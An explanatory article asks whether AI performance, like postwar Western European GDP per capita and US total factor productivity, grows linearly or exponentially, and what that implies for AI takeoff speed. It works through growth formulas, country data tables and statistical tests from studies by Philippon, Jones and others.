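# Does AI performance grow linearly, as GDP per capita did in post-war Europe, and what would that imply for takeoff speed?

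## What is the difference between linear and exponential growth, and how can data tell them apart?

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. Since 1950, real GDP per capita (yearly output per person, adjusted for inflation) has risen by a roughly constant amount each year in many Western European countries. That amount is a shrinking share of a growing total, so the percentage growth rate has fallen. On some measures of artificial intelligence (AI), the best score also rises by about the same number of points each year. Other measures double at regular intervals.

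Whether growth is linear or exponential matters for the debate over takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI, or its effect on the economy, moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. Researchers define takeoff in several ways. Linear growth seems to suggest a gradual takeoff, while exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, seems to suggest a fast one. Whether that inference holds depends on what is being measured and how much each additional point on the scale is worth. Economists have gathered evidence on output and AI researchers have gathered evidence on AI, largely separately, so a comparison has to start with the terms and arithmetic both fields need.

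### What the two records measure

The World Bank's *GDP per capita (constant LCU)* is a standard version of the economic series. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total income earned from producing goods and services in a territory over a given period. Statisticians divide it by the population and restate it in the prices of one reference year. "LCU" stands for local currency units, so comparing yearly gains between Sweden and France requires converting kronor and euros to a common unit. Percentage growth rates don't need this conversion, which is one reason they are popular.

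GDP per capita can rise because people work longer hours or have more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the usual formula, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight of capital (often about 0.3) and A is TFP. If the same workers with the same machines produce 2% more than last year, TFP has risen by 2%. The OECD's *Identifying the Main Drivers of Productivity Growth* calls TFP multifactor productivity. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate it as a residual. The OECD cautions that this residual mixes technological change with economies of scale, changes in how much of their capacity firms use, and measurement error.

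The closest thing AI has to a national statistic is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* warns that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real applications.

AI researchers and economists also both use the term "frontier". In AI, it means the best score any model has reached by a given date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of the world's most advanced systems since November 2023. In economics, the frontier is the most productive countries. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) uses the United States as the frontier since the Second World War and Britain as the frontier before 1914. An AI frontier cannot fall, because a record stands until another model beats it, whereas GDP per capita drops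 in every serious recession. Some of the smoothness of AI charts comes from measuring the frontier this way.

### Three curves from the same starting point

Linear growth follows the formula y = a + bt, where a is the starting level, b the yearly gain and t the number of years elapsed. The growth rate at any moment is b/y, and the time to double from there is y/b, so as y rises, the growth rate falls and the doubling time lengthens. For example, a level of 100 that gains 2.5 a year grows by 2.5% at first and takes 40 years to double. After those 40 years it stands at 200, grows by 1.25% a year and needs another 80 years to double. After 60 years it stands at 250, grows by 1% a year and needs another 100 years to double.

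These figures are close to the real ones for the United States. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) sets US TFP to 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. Trend growth therefore started at 2.5% a year, halved after 40 years and fell to about 1% after 60.

The formula for exponential growth is y = a·exp(gt), where exp(gt) is 2.718… raised to the power gt. The growth rate g is constant, and so is the doubling time, 0.69/g, which is just under 28 years at 2.5% growth. A series that starts at 100 and grows at 2.5% reaches 272 after 40 years, when its yearly gain is 6.8, and 448 after 60. The curve becomes a straight line if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the level, so people often call exponential growth "log-linear".

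Hyperbolic growth is faster still. Its formula is y = a + k/(T − t), where k is a constant and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. When a is zero, the growth rate is 1/(T − t), which rises in proportion to y. A hyperbolic series that starts at 100 with 2.5% growth doubles in 20 years and again in another 10. By year 40, when the linear series has doubled once, the hyperbolic formula no longer gives a finite number.

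| Years elapsed | Linear: level | Linear: growth rate | Linear: years to double | Exponential: level | Exponential: yearly gain | Hyperbolic: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.5% | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 125 | 2.0% | 50 | 128 | 3.2 | 133 |
| 20 | 150 | 1.7% | 60 | 165 | 4.1 | 200 |
| 40 | 200 | 1.25% | 80 | 272 | 6.8 | infinite |
| 60 | 250 | 1.0% | 100 | 448 | 11.2 | – |

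The same economy can resemble different curves over different periods. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a Roots of Progress blog post on Philippon's work, points out that output grew faster than exponentially over the very long run and has grown more slowly than exponentially in recent decades. The blogger thinks no single model yet explains both.

### Slowing down is not the same as stopping

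The linear series in the table gains the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slows from the first year onward. Its absolute growth would slow only if the yearly gain shrank, say from 2.5 to 2. People discussing the "productivity slowdown" often confuse these two kinds of slowing. Someone who expects constant percentage growth sees a slowdown in postwar US TFP, but Philippon sees none because the yearly increments have held up. He does find smaller increments in the euro area since the 1990s.

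Growth stops when the gain reaches zero. An AI system's benchmark score stops growing once the system answers every question correctly, even if its abilities keep improving. Linear growth never stops, because the gain stays constant. Its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but its level rises without limit.

Percentage growth can fall even while the yearly gains get bigger. In Philippon's model, TFP rises in a straight line, and firms add equipment as better technology makes it worthwhile. In the long run, output per hour worked is then proportional to TFP raised to the power 1/(1 − α), or about 1.43 when α is 0.3. If TFP follows the linear series in the table and output per hour also starts at 100, output per hour reaches about 269 after 40 years and 370 after 60. The yearly gain rises from 3.6 at the start to 4.8 after 40 years and 5.3 after 60, while the growth rate falls from 3.6%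 to 1.8% and then 1.4%.

Linear growth in TFP therefore differs from linear growth in GDP per capita. If hours worked per person stay the same, GDP per capita should rise by slightly more each year when TFP grows linearly, and TFP must be rising by slightly less each year when GDP per capita grows linearly.

### How long a record has to be

Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart early on. After ten years, the linear and exponential series in the table are at 125 and 128, a difference that one bad recession could hide.

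Jones and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how long to wait. Let the starting level be 1 and suppose the initial growth rate g is known. After t years the linear series stands at 1 + gt. The exponential series stands at exp(gt), which for small values of gt is close to 1 + gt + (gt)²/2. The gap between them is therefore about (gt)²/2. Now suppose that the measured values scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of σ, and that an observer wants the gap to be n standard deviations wide before choosing. Setting (gt)²/2 equal to nσ and solving for t gives

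t ≈ √(2nσ)/g.

With growth of 2% a year, noise of 1% and a gap of two standard deviations, the square root is 0.2, so it takes 10 years to tell linear from exponential growth. Jones and colleagues estimate about 12 years if the noise grows in proportion to the level.

Halving the growth rate doubles the years of data needed to tell linear from exponential growth, and so does quadrupling the noise. An economy that grows by 0.5% a year would need 40 years of data. This is why Philippon finds that linear and exponential forecasts do about equally well for many countries before 1914, when growth was mostly slow. For a quantity that grows by half each year, the formula gives little more than a year, even with noise as high as 10%. AI records cover only a few years, compared with 70 years of national accounts, but a short record of a fast-changing quantity can be as informative as a long record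 of a slow-changing one.

Ten years is optimistic, though, because the rule takes the growth rate as known and assumes that the underlying trend never shifts. Real trends do shift. Philippon estimates that the yearly gain in US TFP more than tripled around 1933, as industry began using electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. A straight line that suddenly steepens looks much like an exponential curve for a while. When Jones and colleagues ran their statistical test on data for 1909 to 1949, the years that the economist Robert Solow used in a founding study of TFP, they found little evidence for either model over the other, even with 40 years of figures. The absence of an upward curve did not begin to show until the late 1960s.

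### Why a good fit proves little

R² is a poor way to tell growth curves apart, although it is the most common measure of how well a curve fits data. It is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, and a perfect fit scores 1. The best-fitting straight line through the first 40 years of the table's exponential series, with no noise added, has an R² of 0.98. Extended to year 80, that line gives a level of about 425, but the true level is 739. The R² is high because it compares the line with a flat average, and almost any rising curve fits steadily rising data better than a flat average does.

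Philippon fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic one (a curve with a t² term) to 130 years of US GDP per capita. Both looked reasonable, and their R² differed by about 1%. But at the end of the period, the exponential curve was off by about $8,000, or 13% of actual GDP per capita. A logarithmic chart makes this error look small.

Forecasting unseen data is a harder test than fitting a curve, because the analyst chooses a and b (or a and g) to keep the misses small on the fitted points. Philippon fitted a linear and an exponential model to US TFP for 1947 to 1983, a period over which the two looked equally good, and then extended both to 2019. The straight line stayed near the actual figures, while the exponential curve ended far above them. Philippon also made rolling forecasts across the record since 1890, each time estimating the trend only from past growth. The exponential model's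 typical error was about a quarter larger than the linear model's for forecasts ten years ahead, and 44% larger for twenty. The gap should widen like this if the exponential model assumes curvature that the data lack.

Jones and colleagues gave the exponential model a better chance by letting the trend drift over time in both models. Each model assigned probabilities to possible levels of US TFP ten years ahead, and scored higher the more probability it had given to the actual level. The exponential model started with 90% of the weight and the linear model with 10%. The linear model's weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100%. Jones and colleagues had reduced the scores' effect on the weights, because noisy data can otherwise produce absurdly confident odds.

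One possible weakness is that Jones and colleagues estimated the typical size of the shocks from the whole record, including years a forecaster could not yet have seen. The linear model was still preferred when the size was re-estimated each year from past data alone. Their claim is also weaker than "growth is linear", because they reject the strong curvature of an exponential but accept that a more gently curved model could fit as well as a straight line. In a later version of the paper, they describe US TFP growth as "conditionally additive".

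A curve that has forecast well can stop doing so when whatever produces the trend changes. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, and they set the date, half in jest, at Friday, November 13. The historian Alan MacEachern says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the equation gave fairly accurate projections through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. World population has since passed 8 billion, and many governments now worry about low birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the equation made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children.

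## Has GDP per capita in Western Europe grown linearly since 1950?

Some Western European countries grew almost linearly for several decades after the war, but others did not, and yearly gains have shrunk since the 2008 financial crisis. French GDP per capita rose by about $490 to $630 a year in each decade from 1960 to 2000, while its percentage growth fell from nearly 5% a year to under 2%. Britain's yearly gains, by contrast, more than doubled between the 1970s and the 1990s. Economists who have tested many countries at once mostly favour linear over exponential growth, but their results vary considerably with the sample's first and last years.

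### Four countries since 1960

The World Bank's figures begin in 1960. The tables below use its *Constant GDP per capita for France* and the matching series for Austria, the United Kingdom and Italy. Values are in US dollars at 2015 prices, as in the World Bank's *GDP per capita (constant 2015 US$)*.

| Year | France | Austria | United Kingdom | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,776 | 11,895 | 15,324 | 9,731 |
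| 1970 | 17,117 | 18,002 | 19,525 | 15,813 |
| 1980 | 23,051 | 25,379 | 23,381 | 21,902 |
| 1990 | 27,993 | 31,167 | 30,071 | 27,625 |
| 2000 | 33,255 | 38,571 | 39,297 | 32,610 |
| 2010 | 35,578 | 43,035 | 42,763 | 31,929 |
| 2024 | 39,683 | 45,959 | 47,961 | 34,495 |

The average yearly gains, with yearly percentage growth in brackets, are as follows.

| Period | France | Austria | United Kingdom | Italy |
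|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | $634 (4.7%) | $611 (4.2%) | $420 (2.5%) | $608 (5.0%) |
| 1970–80 | $593 (3.0%) | $738 (3.5%) | $386 (1.8%) | $609 (3.3%) |
| 1980–90 | $494 (2.0%) | $579 (2.1%) | $669 (2.5%) | $572 (2.3%) |
| 1990–2000 | $526 (1.7%) | $740 (2.2%) | $923 (2.7%) | $498 (1.7%) |
| 2000–10 | $232 (0.7%) | $446 (1.1%) | $347 (0.8%) | −$68 (−0.2%) |
| 2010–24 | $293 (0.8%) | $209 (0.5%) | $371 (0.8%) | $183 (0.6%) |

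Austria comes closest to a straight line up to 2000. Its gains varied between $579 and $740 with no clear trend, and its growth rate halved. Italy's gains were steady until about 1980 and then slipped. After 2000 Italy stopped growing for a long time, and its GDP per capita did not pass its 2007 peak until 2023. Britain's growth rate stayed fairly steady at roughly 2% to 3% until the crisis, while its gains climbed.

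*Real GDP per capita since 1870* (Kitov and Kitov, 2012) plots each year's gain in GDP per capita against its level for 13 developed economies from 1950 to 2011, using data from the Conference Board, an American business research group. Under linear growth the gain does not depend on the level, so the plot is flat. Under exponential growth of 2% a year the gain is always 2% of the level, so the plot has a slope of 0.02. Only Australia's slope differed significantly from zero. Up to 2007 it was 0.024, about what exponential growth of 2.4% a year would produce.

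Kitov and Kitov attribute fluctuations in American growth to the number of nine-year-olds, which is an unusual theory, but the slope test does not depend on it. They also found that GDP per capita rose about 8 times as steeply after 1950 as before 1940 in France, and about 16 times as steeply in Austria. A single straight line can therefore describe the postwar decades but not the whole period since 1870.

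The choice of data matters too. The Maddison Project, a widely used collection of historical estimates, changes the growth rates that countries reported for 1990 to 2011. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the project adds a fixed correction to each country's growth in every year of that period to join price comparisons from 1990 and 2011. This makes the series better for comparing income levels but worse for judging the shape of one country's growth. *Real GDP per capita* (Kitov and Kitov, 2021) reports that Britain grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s in the Maddison data and by 2.7% in the World Bank's. Since 1955, British GDP per capita has multiplied by 3.0 in the Maddison data and by 3.5 in data from Britain's statistics office.

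### Testing many countries at once

Wibe and Carlén (2006), in *Is Post-War Economic Growth Exponential?*, studied GDP per capita in 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in three country aggregates. They used the Box-Cox method, which replaces each value y with (y^λ − 1)/λ and finds the λ at which the model best fits the data. In a model of growth over time, a λ of 1 means that GDP per capita grows linearly. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the logarithm of y, so a best-fitting λ near 0 means exponential growth. A λ between 0 and 1 means that yearly gains rise, but by a smaller percentage than GDP per capita does.

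Wibe and Carlén concluded that growth in these countries was "more or less" linear and "definitely not exponential". Their data ended in 2005, so the financial crisis cannot explain the result.

Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, object that this work ignored a common feature of economic series, which is that one year's distance from the trend depends on the previous year's. A recession, for example, can lower GDP per capita for many years. A test that treats those years as independent evidence will overstate the certainty of its result. Lange and colleagues set out to repeat the comparison with newer data and methods that account for this dependence.

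Their sample has 14 countries in Western and Southern Europe, along with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The data run from 1960 to 2013, or from 1970 for Switzerland and New Zealand. They left out Germany because its figures from before and after reunification in 1990 are hard to combine. In the Maddison figures that Kitov and Kitov list, Germany's yearly gains fall from about $520 in the 1970s to $290 in the 1980s and then jump to $800 in the 1990s, which is hard to interpret as a single trend.

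Lange and colleagues first used R² to compare how well the straight line and the exponential curve fit. The straight line had the higher R² in 12 of the 18 countries. In Austria its R² was 0.995, against 0.971 for the exponential curve. The exponential curve fit better in Britain (0.970 against 0.960), Sweden, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Australia and New Zealand.

The straight line had its largest advantage over the exponential curve in Italy, where it scored 0.953 against 0.891. But Italy's yearly gains had been shrinking since the 1980s and turned negative after 2000, so a straight line describes that record poorly, though better than an exponential curve does.

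The main test uses ARIMA models, a standard family of models for series in which shocks persist. These models work with the change in GDP per capita from one year to the next instead of its level. They let each change depend on the changes and the unexplained shocks of recent years, in this case up to three years back. Lange and colleagues added a trend to the yearly gain, which in the simplest version is

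gain in year t = b(1 + r)^(t−1) + a random shock,

where b is the initial gain and r is the rate at which the gain itself grows. If r is zero, the gain is constant and growth is linear. If the economy grows exponentially by 2% a year, the gain also grows by 2% a year, so r is 2%. Lange and colleagues tried 50 values of r from 0 to 6% and chose the one with the best score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

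The best value was exactly zero in 11 of the 18 countries. It was below 0.4% in Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and Luxembourg, so their growth was close to linear on this test even though the exponential curve had the higher R². In Italy the best value by AIC was 6%, the highest available, but this fit had an implausible negative starting gain, and the best value by a stricter criterion was zero. Lange and colleagues concluded that Italian growth was hardly predictable with this kind of model. The version published in 2018 also counts 11 countries as linear. It classes five as exponential at rates below the 2–3% that policy institutions regard as normal, and two at higher rates.

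The range of values for r contains no negative numbers, so a country whose yearly gains were shrinking would usually be classified as linear. The test can show that growth was slower than exponential, but it cannot distinguish a constant yearly gain from a falling one.

### How much depends on the financial crisis

When Lange and colleagues ended the sample in 2007, they found linear growth in only four of the 18 countries: Canada, France, Italy and Portugal. The table shows the value of r selected using the AIC for each country and period, sorted by the results up to 2007.

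| Country | 1960–2013 | 1960–2007 | 1970–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 6.00% | 0 | 5.51% |
| Belgium | 0 | 0.12% | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0.12% | 0 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0.37% | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 0.74% | 0 |
| Austria | 0 | 0.86% | 0 |
| Norway | 0 | 1.10% | 0 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 1.59% | 0 |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 2.20% | 2.33% |
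| Australia | 1.10% | 2.45% | 1.72% |
| Finland | 0 | 2.82% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.25% | 3.18% | 0 |
| Switzerland | 0.12% | 3.31% | 0.12% |
| Luxembourg | 0.37% | 4.41% | 0 |
| New Zealand | 1.35% | 4.41% | 1.35% |

Six years of data changed the British result from gains that double every 22 years to gains that hardly grow. Finland's estimate fell from 2.82% to zero. These years have so much influence because the model squares each deviation from the trend, and the deviations were very large. British GDP per capita fell by about $2,400 in 2009, after average gains of about $630 a year since 1960.

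The earlier result still partly holds. Belgium, Spain, Denmark, the United States and Austria had values of r below 1% up to 2007, well short of ordinary exponential growth. A sample that ends in 2007 will also tend to show rising gains, because that year was the peak of a boom. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the period, and claim only that constant gains "might be closer to the truth" in some mature economies.

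Kitov and Kitov's slopes for Austria show the same sensitivity. The slope of the yearly gain against the level was 0.012 for data up to 2007, 0.006 for data up to 2011, and 0.001 in their 2021 paper, which uses the Maddison data up to 2018. Kitov and Kitov take this to confirm that gains return to a constant average after a period of above-average gains. But a lasting slowdown after 2007 would also pull the slope towards zero, so the falling slope is weak evidence for their view.

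Britain's record has led to a similar disagreement. In a 2015 discussion paper, *Reviewing Long Run Trends in Productivity*, the British consultancy SQW fitted straight lines and exponential curves to GDP per hour worked in 36 advanced economies from 1950 to 2014. The straight line fitted better in 28 of them, including Germany. In Britain it fitted only slightly better, and the exponential curve had fitted better until 2008. SQW suggests that Britain's weak productivity after 2008 was a correction back to its long-run line, following unusually fast growth from 1997 to 2008.

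To support this, SQW imagined a forecaster in 1994 who projected British output per hour 20 years ahead from the record since 1974. By 2014, the exponential forecast would have been 26% too high and the linear one 7% too high. With the World Bank's figures for GDP per capita, projecting the average gain between 1974 and 1993 gives a linear forecast for 2014 that is 8% too low, while projecting the average growth rate gives an exponential forecast that is 3% too high. By 2024, the linear forecast is 4% too low and the exponential one 16% too high. The better model therefore depends on the measure of output and the year chosen for the comparison.

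### Catch-up growth as an alternative explanation

After the war, Western European firms could adopt production methods that American firms had already developed. The resulting fast growth, which economists call catch-up or convergence, slowed as the technology gap narrowed. This growth was separate from reconstruction, because Western Europe had regained its highest prewar income levels by about 1950.

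Catch-up growth could also explain the straight lines. Suppose an economy starts at 100 in 1960 and grows by 4.5% a year until 1973, then by 2% a year until 2007. Its average gain is 5.9 a year in the first period and 5.0 in the second. These averages are so close that a straight line fits the whole record fairly well, even though growth was exponential in both periods. A deep recession in 2008 would pull down the end of the curve and make the line fit even better.

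Lange and colleagues tried to remove catch-up growth by starting the sample in 1970. If fast growth in the 1960s had made growth look linear, more countries should then have looked exponential. Instead, the number with an r of exactly zero rose from 11 to 13. This counts against catch-up as the whole explanation, but the sample still includes the crisis, and they did not report a test that left out both the 1960s and the years after 2007.

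The World Bank's figures allow a rough version of that test. In the invented economy, the yearly gain rises from 3.5 just after 1973 to 6.8 in 2007, whereas under linear growth it would stay the same. The years 1973, 1990 and 2007 are 17 years apart, and each came near the end of a boom, which limits the distortion from recessions. The next table adds the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* as a benchmark.

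| Country | 1960–73 | 1973–90 | 1990–2007 | 2007–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $670 (4.7%) | $501 (2.2%) | $490 (1.5%) | $198 (0.5%) |
| Austria | $681 (4.4%) | $613 (2.4%) | $730 (2.0%) | $141 (0.3%) |
| Italy | $604 (4.7%) | $591 (2.7%) | $384 (1.3%) | $20 (0.1%) |
| United Kingdom | $509 (2.8%) | $478 (1.9%) | $871 (2.4%) | $181 (0.4%) |
| United States | $693 (3.0%) | $653 (2.0%) | $875 (1.9%) | $733 (1.2%) |

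France fits the linear account best. Its gains were almost identical in 1973–90 and 1990–2007, after the fastest catch-up had ended and before the crisis began. Exponential growth at the 1973–90 rate would have raised the gain in the second period to about $720. Gains did fall after 1973, from $670 to about $500, so the French record since 1960 looks more like a line with one bend than a single straight line.

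Austria's growth was faster than linear but slower than exponential. Its gain rose from $613 to $730, whereas linear growth would have kept it at $613 and exponential growth would have raised it to about $920. Italy's growth was slower than linear.

Britain is the clearest case against linear growth before 2008. It had less catching up to do, because its GDP per capita in 1960 was 81% of the American level at 2015 exchange rates, compared with 63% in Austria, 57% in France and 51% in Italy. If catch-up growth can make an exponential trend look linear, the underlying trend should be easiest to see in Britain, where growth was at least exponential. The United States, which was not catching up with a richer country, grew by almost exactly the same percentage in 1973–90 and 1990–2007.

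The other countries are harder to classify. In the results up to 2007, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and Luxembourg resemble Britain, with gains that grew by more than 2% a year. Belgium, Portugal and Spain resemble France, but catch-up followed by slower exponential growth would also produce an r near zero over 1960–2007. The R² results are ambiguous in the same way, and so is Wibe and Carlén's finding, because their postwar data include the catch-up years.

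### What the years since 2013 add

Neither linear nor exponential growth continued unbroken through 2024 in the four European countries. A straight line drawn through the 1973 and 2007 levels and extended to 2024 ends 13% to 23% above the actual figures. An exponential curve through the same two points ends 25% to 38% above them. The straight line is closer, but yearly gains did not stay constant after 2007. They fell by more than half in France and by much more in Austria and Italy.

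The American result is more favourable to linear growth. The same straight line ends within 1% of actual US GDP per capita in 2024, while the exponential curve is 13% too high. This is surprising after 34 years of nearly constant percentage growth, and it means that a good exponential fit up to 2007 was a poor guide to the following years. American gains dipped after 2007 but still averaged more than $700 a year, while European gains collapsed. By 2024, French GDP per capita had fallen back to 60% of the American level and Italian to 52%, about the same shares as in 1960.

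Europe's break is harder to explain as a temporary recession because growth in Britain, France and Austria has not returned to its old pace. From 2013 to 2024, GDP per capita rose by an average of $398 a year in Britain, $312 in France and $192 in Austria, all well below the gains of 1990–2007. Italy gained $379 a year, about the same as in 1990–2007, but it started from the bottom of a second recession. The pandemic accounts for part of the weakness. British GDP per capita was almost the same in 2024 as in 2019, and Austria's was lower. France, which has a figure for 2025, gained $235 that year.

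Some smaller economies did better. In the Maddison data that Kitov and Kitov use, the average annual gain in GDP per capita rose after 2000 from $509 to $630 in Sweden and from $672 to $1,007 in Switzerland. In the Netherlands, the average from 2001 to 2018 matched the average since 1960. The Maddison Project reports more growth for these countries than the OECD or the Conference Board does, so the contrast with France and Italy may be somewhat too large.

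The record since the crisis is too short to show whether the new, slower growth is linear or exponential. French and British GDP per capita grew by about 0.8% a year from 2013 to 2024. At that rate, linear and exponential growth from the same starting level would be less than 2% apart after 25 years. A single shock can be much larger than that gap. British GDP per capita fell by 10% in 2020 and recovered most of the loss the next year.

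## Why might an economy add a constant amount each year?

An economy adds a constant amount each year if new ideas raise productivity by about the same amount however productive the economy already is. Philippon proposed this explanation in 2022, arguing that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge but do not multiply it. He applies it to total factor productivity (TFP), not to GDP per capita, and linear growth fits TFP in more countries than it fits GDP per capita. The explanation's weakness is that research effort has grown many times over without making the yearly additions to TFP any larger.

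### The additive model and its rival

Jones and colleagues compare model A, for additive, with model G, for geometric, which is another word for exponential. In model A, this year's TFP is last year's plus an increment b and a random shock:

A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + shock.

In model G, this year's TFP is last year's multiplied by a growth factor and a random shock:

A(t) = A(t−1) × (1 + g(t)) × shock.

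Both b and g can drift from year to year, so model G can respond to a slowdown by lowering g.

US data favoured the linear model, model A, in both of the earlier tests (the forecast from 1983 and the Bayesian comparison, which ended with nearly all the weight on model A). Exponential growth can look linear by chance, so Philippon simulated 5,000 economies that grew exponentially for 73 years, with the average growth and volatility of postwar US TFP. The linear model forecast better in about a quarter of them. But its advantage was as large as in the real data (about 1.5% of average TFP, ten years ahead) in only 2% of the simulations, or 4% of those in which growth slowed in the second half.

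Some of the linear model's success comes from the size of the yearly swings, not from the trend. Swings in US TFP have shrunk in percentage terms since the war but stayed about the same size in absolute terms, a pattern the linear model fits automatically. The blog post *Report likelihood ratios* calculates that the linear model made the US figures since 1954 about 50 times as probable as the exponential model did. When both models had an extra parameter for shrinking swings, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who started at even odds would then give the linear model a 61% chance.

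Jones and colleagues tried something similar on data back to 1890. They let the size of the shocks change three times in each model, and the weight on model A still ended near 1. They scored ten-year forecasts, in which curvature matters more than in one-year forecasts. But forecasts made in consecutive years share nine years of shocks, so one long miss counts several times. They damped the scores, which only roughly offsets this. The postwar US record favours the linear model, but probably less decisively than a weight near 1 suggests.

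### Other countries and professional forecasters

Philippon ran the same kind of forecast for 23 mostly rich countries. On average, the exponential model's ten-year errors were about 30% larger than the linear model's over 1890–2019, and 40% to 60% larger over 1950–2019. For the postwar period, Jones and colleagues found that the exponential model's error was 1.8 times the linear model's in France and about 2.2 times in Britain, Austria and Italy.

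Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, because Irish GDP differs greatly from Irish national income. But in their list of ten-year errors, the linear model does better than the exponential model in Ireland and worse in Greece, where its error is 59% larger. In Philippon's earlier Bayesian test, both models fit Ireland poorly and neither was clearly better.

A reader of the blog The Roots of Progress pointed out that catch-up growth complicates this evidence. The same problem arose with GDP per capita. Taiwan started far behind the frontier, and its TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, almost in a straight line. South Korea's TFP growth was also close to linear. China's record is ambiguous because its growth took off around 1980 and sped up again after 2000.

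Jones and colleagues also tested the models on professional forecasts. They used ten-year forecasts of US labour productivity from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which start in 1992, and forecasts over various horizons from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. They converted these to TFP and compared how well each model explained them. They again started with a 0.9 prior on exponential growth, but the weight on model A rose to almost 1, although it fell back for the Council's optimistic forecasts of 2017–21. Model A also predicted actual TFP better than the forecasters did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

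This evidence is indirect. At 1.5% growth, a straight line and an exponential curve that start at the same rate are only about 1% apart after ten years. The forecasters may have expected slow growth without having a view on whether it was linear.

### From productivity to GDP per capita

When TFP (A) grows linearly, output per hour worked (y) curves upward because firms also add machines. They keep buying until the last machine earns what it costs. In Philippon's model, this happens when k^(1−α) is proportional to A, where k is capital per hour worked. Substituting that into y = A·k^α gives the earlier result that y is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at 0.3, doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. Better technology contributes a factor of 2, and the additional machines contribute a factor of 1.35.

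So y^0.7, not y, should grow linearly. If hours worked per person stay constant, the same is true of GDP per capita, and the prediction falls between those of linear and exponential growth. The next table applies this to the World Bank figures, extending each country's record from 1973 to 1990 to predict 1990–2007.

| Country | Yearly gain, 1973–90 | Prediction for 1990–2007: linear GDP per capita | Prediction: linear TFP | Prediction: exponential growth | Actual gain, 1990–2007 |
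|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $500 | $500 | $550 | $720 | $490 |
| Austria | $610 | $610 | $680 | $920 | $730 |
| Italy | $590 | $590 | $660 | $930 | $380 |
| United Kingdom | $480 | $480 | $520 | $660 | $870 |
| United States | $650 | $650 | $710 | $910 | $880 |

Austria came closest to the linear-TFP prediction. Britain gained more than any of the three formulas predicts, and the American gain was close to the exponential prediction. Over the longer period to 2024, though, linear TFP is the most accurate for the United States. Extending the American record from 1973–90 to 2024 gives a level 3% too low with linear TFP, 8% too low with constant gains in GDP per capita, and 15% too high with exponential growth.

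France and Italy gained less than linear TFP growth implies, so either their TFP increments shrank or people worked fewer hours. In Philippon's estimates, the euro area's average annual increment, measured in units of US TFP in 1947, fell from 0.037 in 1947–1990 to 0.016 in 1991–2019. Philippon thinks this drop is too large for the end of catch-up growth alone to explain. Over the same two periods, the US increment rose from 0.023 to 0.027 and Sweden's from 0.022 to 0.028, while Denmark's stayed at 0.026.

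Additive growth therefore does not fully explain France's nearly constant gains in GDP per capita. Investment in machines should have made the gains grow, and smaller TFP increments should have made them shrink. These two effects roughly cancelled out, but Philippon's theory does not require them to.

The result also depends on what counts as TFP. Philippon's preferred series includes the effect of a better-educated workforce. Without that effect, the US increments shrink slightly over time, although the decline is not statistically significant. Philippon warns that growth could slow if the US cannot repeat the educational gains of the twentieth century.

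### How existing knowledge affects new ideas

Economists use an idea production function to describe how research effort turns into new ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate such functions from data. The economist Charles Jones (not the Callum Jones who wrote with Philippon) used this form in 1995:

dA/dt = A^φ · L.

Here dA/dt is the yearly gain in TFP and L is research effort. L usually stands for human researchers, though AI systems that do research would add to it. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is 1, doubling TFP doubles what each researcher adds. If φ is 0, existing knowledge doesn't affect what each researcher adds. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder, perhaps because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

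Dividing both sides by A gives TFP's growth rate, L·A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, a rising A lowers this rate and a rising L raises it. If L grows at a steady rate n, the two effects balance when TFP grows at n/(1−φ). The table shows the results for three values of φ.

| φ | TFP if research effort is constant | TFP if research effort grows at rate n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential, because the growth rate itself rises at rate n |
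| 0 | Linear growth | Growing increments, approaching exponential growth at rate n |
| −1 | Shrinking increments, with TFP rising like the square root of time | Approaching exponential growth at rate n/2 |

Standard theories of growth set φ to 1, which Philippon finds implausible. He gives the example of a microscope that helps researchers discover molecules, which improve people's health. The microscope's benefit to research ends with those discoveries. For exponential growth, the new molecules would have to help build better microscopes, which would lead to more molecules, and so on.

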